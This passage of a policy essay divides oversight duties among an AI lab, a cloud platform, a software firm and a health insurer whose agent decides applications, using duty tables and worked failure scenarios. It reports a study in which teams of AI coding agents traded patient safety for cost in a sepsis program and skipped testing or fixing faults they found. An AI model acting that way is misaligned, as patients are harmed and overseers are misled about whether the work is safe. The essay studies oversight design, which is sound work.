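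Finally, the lab, the software firm and the insurer have no common superior who could write one rule for all of them, as Worley Hospital did for sponge counts. In the EU, they don't even have the same regulator.

| Surgical rule | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Each professional answers for their own work | Yes | Duties follow roles, since one company may have several |
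| A written manual names who counts the sponges | Yes | Contracts have to do this, because the companies have no common employer |
| A missing sponge leads to an X-ray that the surgeon can't refuse | Yes | Underwriters reread refusals, and the sales department can't cancel the check |
| Anyone on the team can hold up the operation | Within each company | Staff can stop their own company's use, not everyone's |
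| The whole team agrees before the incision | Partly | Each deployer accepts or declines an update for itself |
| The hospital oversees everyone who works there | No | Several companies have to share this job |

### Could a cloud platform be the hospital?

The cloud platform is the obvious candidate for the hospital's role. It provides the equipment, decides which models to admit, and can remove them. It also serves many developers and deployers, so it could set one rule for all of them, such as requiring developers to keep the old version of a model running for 90 days after an update. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a similar role in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026). An orchestrated service provider integrates and governs models for businesses, and is responsible for controls on security, privacy and compliance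 risks.

The arguments against making platforms the overseers are stronger. A hospital employs nurses who can see a patient's toes turning dark, whereas a platform doesn't know which applicants were healthy and would need their medical records to find out. Some chains also have no platform, since a deployer can use the developer's own interface or run open weights itself. A platform that sells its own models has a commercial interest in how strictly it treats its rivals' models. And a few cloud companies already supply most of the market, so making them overseers would give them even more power.

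Platforms don't seem to want the job either. Microsoft makes customers responsible for meeting the laws and safety standards that apply to agents they build with its tools, and lists insurance and healthcare among the areas that call for caution. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT systems, has published a comparison in which the developer is a car manufacturer, the platform a dealership and the customer the driver. Under this comparison, the platform should log and monitor use, filter content, and pass the developer's terms on to customers. The dealership describes present contracts better than the hospital does, because a dealer has to sell a sound car but doesn't supervise the driving.

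A platform could reasonably take on some of a hospital's duties, such as providing safe equipment, running some checks on the models it admits, and setting a few common rules. It couldn't supervise the care. The insurer is better placed to do that, because it chose the agent, employs medical underwriters, and is the company the applicant approached. A draft by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body for US state insurance regulators, would likewise keep insurers "ultimately accountable" for all outcomes of the outside models they use (NAIC, 2025). This would protect one insurer's applicants, but not those of other insurers with the same fault.

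### Why each task needs one lead

If several companies share a task, each may assume that another is doing it. In the best recent experiment on this, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight coders) that all ran on the same model.

In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

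Teams tended to choose money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught 16 to 17 fewer of the 28 test cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. But the gap wasn't always larger for more capable models. When the job was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17.

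The agents in a team mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished product, discover that it would miss patients, or try to fix it if they discovered the problem. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call the problem diffusion of responsibility.

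Several natural remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, review by other agents, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, meaning one coder who had to make sure the finished system was safe and could change any part of it. A safety lead without the specification worked well on the sepsis task with three of the models. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped in a separate test on writing consulting proposals.

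Unlike companies, the agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had a common goal and a shared workspace, with no contracts, customers or lawyers. Companies have more reasons to keep quiet about a fault, but they can also be sued for neglecting a task they accepted, which may make them more careful than the agents. The safety lead could rewrite anyone's code, whereas an insurer can't alter a lab's model. The evidence on the cause is also mixed, because the three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender task. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgements.

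Even so, the result is a reason to distrust contracts in which all parties "share responsibility for safety". The researchers gave the coders a similar instruction, and it didn't reliably work.

### A division of duties for the health insurer

This example uses the large insurer whose agent decides 300 applications an hour. The agent runs on a cloud platform, and the software firm maintains it for this insurer and four others. Each task below has one lead, who must act without being asked, and a backup in case the lead fails. The numbers are starting points that a real insurer would adjust.

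| Task | Lead | Backup | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch outcomes | Insurer, by rereading 30 refusals | Software firm, by comparing refusal rates across its insurers | Every day, and after every update | 2 hours after an update; daily for the comparison |
| Watch for misuse | Cloud platform | Lab | A flagged account or signs of stolen credentials | 1 hour if an attack may be in progress, otherwise 1 day |
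| Test updates | Software firm | Insurer, with cases the firm has never seen | Any new model version or fine-tune | Before the update goes live |
| Warn others | Software firm | Lab | A fault that other customers may share | 2 hours for the firm, then 4 for the lab |
| Stop | Insurer | Software firm, for that insurer only | Two or more wrong refusals among the 30, or an unexplained gap between insurers | 15 minutes; the backup acts after 1 hour |
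| Restart | Senior medical underwriter | Named deputy, also independent of sales | The repaired agent is ready for review | 2 days to accept it or say what is missing |

The insurer takes the lead in monitoring outcomes because it has the applicants' records and people who can judge them. It checks a sample of 30 refusals and raises an alarm if two or more are wrong. If one refusal in a hundred is normally wrong, a sample will cause a false alarm about 3.6% of the time, or roughly once a month with daily samples. After the lab's faulty update, one refusal in six is wrong, and the same rule catches the fault 97% of the time. Checking 30 refusals at ten minutes each takes five hours of work, so three underwriters can finish within two hours of an update.

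The platform leads on misuse because it runs the model and keeps the records. It should send the lab a description of anything strange, but not the prompts.

The insurer's test cases have to be secret, because a second test adds little if the firm has already trained or tested its agent on the same cases.

The software firm takes the lead in warning the agent's other users because it knows who they are. The insurer doesn't, and it may not be eager to help its competitors. The lab can warn the other software firms that built on the same update.

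Any underwriter at the insurer can stop the agent's refusals by sending them all to staff. The lab and the platform have no part in this row, but they would keep the right to suspend accounts during an attack or when lives are in danger. Only the insurer can restart the agent, because its applicants bear the risk.

This division of duties binds no one until it is written into the contracts. The lab would also have to promise advance notice of updates and continued access to the old version.

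### A faulty update that reaches everyone

Suppose twenty insurers of this size use agents built on the lab's model, and four software firms each serve five of them. The lab's update passes both sets of tests because neither includes enough people who have recovered from an old illness. Each agent then wrongly refuses six people an hour.

At one insurer, the underwriters finish rereading the first 30 refusals after two hours and find several wrong ones. Fifteen minutes later, the insurer starts sending every refusal to staff. By then the agent has wrongly refused about 14 people. To find them, the insurer has to reread all of the roughly 81 refusals since the update, which takes less than 14 hours of work.

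If the other nineteen insurers skipped their own checks, they depend on the warnings. The software firm takes its full two hours to warn its other four customers and the lab, so those four insurers stop 4.5 hours after the update. The lab takes four more hours to warn the other three firms, which take another two hours to warn their customers, so the last fifteen insurers stop 10.5 hours after the update.

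| What happens | People wrongly refused at all twenty insurers |
|---|---|
| Every insurer rereads 30 refusals and finds the fault | 270 |
| One insurer finds it, and the others wait for warnings | About 1,070 |
| Nobody acts for 72 hours | 8,640 |

Warnings prevent most of the harm, but they are a poor substitute for each insurer's own check. They would work faster if the first insurer could write to the lab directly and the lab could reach every insurer through one mailing list.

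The lab can leave the update in place for its other customers, as long as it keeps the old version available to the software firms while they look for a fix.

### A harmful fine-tune that affects one insurer

Now suppose the software firm fine-tunes a version of the agent on one insurer's past decisions. For years that insurer's staff turned down many people who had once had depression, even when they had fully recovered. The new agent refuses half of such applicants, although the firm's other insurance clients refuse only a tenth.

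The insurer's checks miss this because its secret test cases come from the same past decisions, and its underwriters, who would have refused the same people, see nothing wrong. The backup works because it uses different evidence. If 15 applicants an hour mention past depression, the firm would expect about 36 refusals among 360 such people in a day, with a standard deviation of 5.7, but it sees 180. By then the agent has wrongly refused 144 people. A weekly comparison would have let that number reach 1,008.

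The usual stop, handing refusals over to staff, doesn't work either, because the staff have the same habit. The firm should instead return this insurer's agent to its previous version. The lab should not suspend the firm's account, because that would cut off four other insurers whose agents are working properly.

This case also shows a weakness in the table. The senior underwriter who decides on the restart may share the habit, so a reviewer from outside the insurer should approve the restart. And if the insurer wanted an agent that turned these people away, the firm would have to choose between stopping it and keeping a customer. Perhaps only a regulator could settle the matter. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, counts at least 25 states with guidance based on a model bulletin. Under that bulletin, regulators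 can ask how AI from an insurer or its suppliers performs. But stopping the agent won't help if the staff keep refusing people by hand.

### How published schemes compare

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) adapts a model that cloud companies have long used to divide security work with their customers. Its main principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party, because otherwise the parties blame each other after an incident. The insurer's table follows the same principle by naming one lead for each task.

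The principle is harder to apply to fine-tuning. CoSAI makes the "model provider" accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for carrying it out. But a model provider can also be a company that significantly modifies someone else's model for distribution, so the software firm might have both roles or only one. The lab and the firm could still argue about who was accountable for a bad fine-tune.

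CoSAI also gives an example with five levels of intervention, from automatic guidance to an emergency shutdown. An "immediate halt" follows a safety violation, takes ten seconds, and needs an incident commander's authority. Ten seconds is barely enough to read an alert, so software would have to halt the system and let the commander review the decision afterwards. An executive or the head of security orders the emergency shutdown, which is for the gravest risks. By analogy with surgery, the seniority needed to order a stop would depend on how many people the stop affects rather than on how bad the danger is, so a clerk who sees an agent deleting medical records should be able to turn it off.

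Unlike the insurer's table, the framework recommends that companies with highly autonomous agents test their kill switches every month or after each deployment. It leaves the consequences of failure to contracts and the law.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies and divides accountability into four layers: the model, the application, human oversight, and governance. The lab and any fine-tuner are accountable for the model, the application developer and the deployer share accountability for the application, and the deployer is accountable in the oversight and governance layers. Cloud platforms are not among the accountable parties. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often fails at the boundary between the deployer's authority and the lab's. A deployer usually can't force a lab to tell it about changes, so the insurer's division of duties depends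 heavily on promises of notice and continued access.

LAAF assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. It acknowledges that agents break this assumption, because an action may be complete before anyone can review it. It suggests approving certain actions in advance, limiting how many an agent can take, and making them reversible. The insurer could follow this advice by holding each refusal letter for a day. The paper is out of date on one point, since it treats the EU's high-risk duties as already in force.

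Neither LAAF nor the insurer's table has been tested in practice. The review also found that the law is most detailed about human oversight and monitoring after release, where there is the least evidence.

### Cost, complacency and control

A small deployer may not be able to afford all this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) has 243 control objectives, and a small insurer would struggle just to read them. But a small insurer also has fewer refusals to reread. One with 200 applications a week refuses about 20, which an underwriter can reread in under four hours. Fixed costs, such as having someone on call at night, are harder to avoid. A small insurer could let its agent refuse people only during office hours, and several insurers could share the cost of a set of secret test cases.

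Microsoft advises companies to start with ready-made products, which minimize the companies' own responsibilities and need for expertise. That helps with security and testing, but no supplier can tell whether a particular refusal was fair. Some American states already require a person to make certain refusals. According to KFF, Illinois requires a clinical peer to make those based on medical necessity. An insurer that can't spare four hours a week could still use an agent to approve people, but it shouldn't let one refuse them.

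A named backup may also make the lead less careful. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or in a team with a robot. On five occasions that the researchers compared, people working alone found 4.2 defects on average, and those with the robot found 3.3. If there was one defect each time, the rate fell from 84% to 66%. Two inspectors who both relaxed this much, and whose mistakes were independent, would miss

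0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 11.6%

of defects. One careful person would miss 16%, so the second inspector still helps, but two careful ones would miss only 2.6%. If both relied on the same evidence, the pair could be worse than one careful person.

This is a good reason to give the backup a different job. The software firm compares rates and never rereads the insurer's sample, so an underwriter can't assume that someone else will catch a bad letter. The insurer could also slip a few deliberately wrong refusals into the daily 30 and record how many the underwriters find. If the underwriters start to miss them, the insurer will know before a real fault occurs.

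The most serious objection is that wider powers to stop AI systems would concentrate control in a few labs. A lab with a legal duty to halt any harmful use would have reason to demand more data from its customers and to suspend them at the first sign of trouble. The division of duties in the insurer's case is meant to avoid this by requiring the lab to issue warnings and keep old versions running, while leaving ordinary stops to the insurer and the software firm. Labs can already suspend customers, and the contracts would limit that power to listed emergencies. In those emergencies, however, a few labs would still decide whether thousands of other companies could keep using their systems.

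Warnings needn't depend on the labs either. Under the regulators' newer draft, NAIC (2026), the registry would record which insurers have bought each supplier's models, and suppliers would have to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. A regulator with that list could warn every affected insurer on the day the first one reported a fault. But the draft now covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies, so it would not help the health insurer's applicants.
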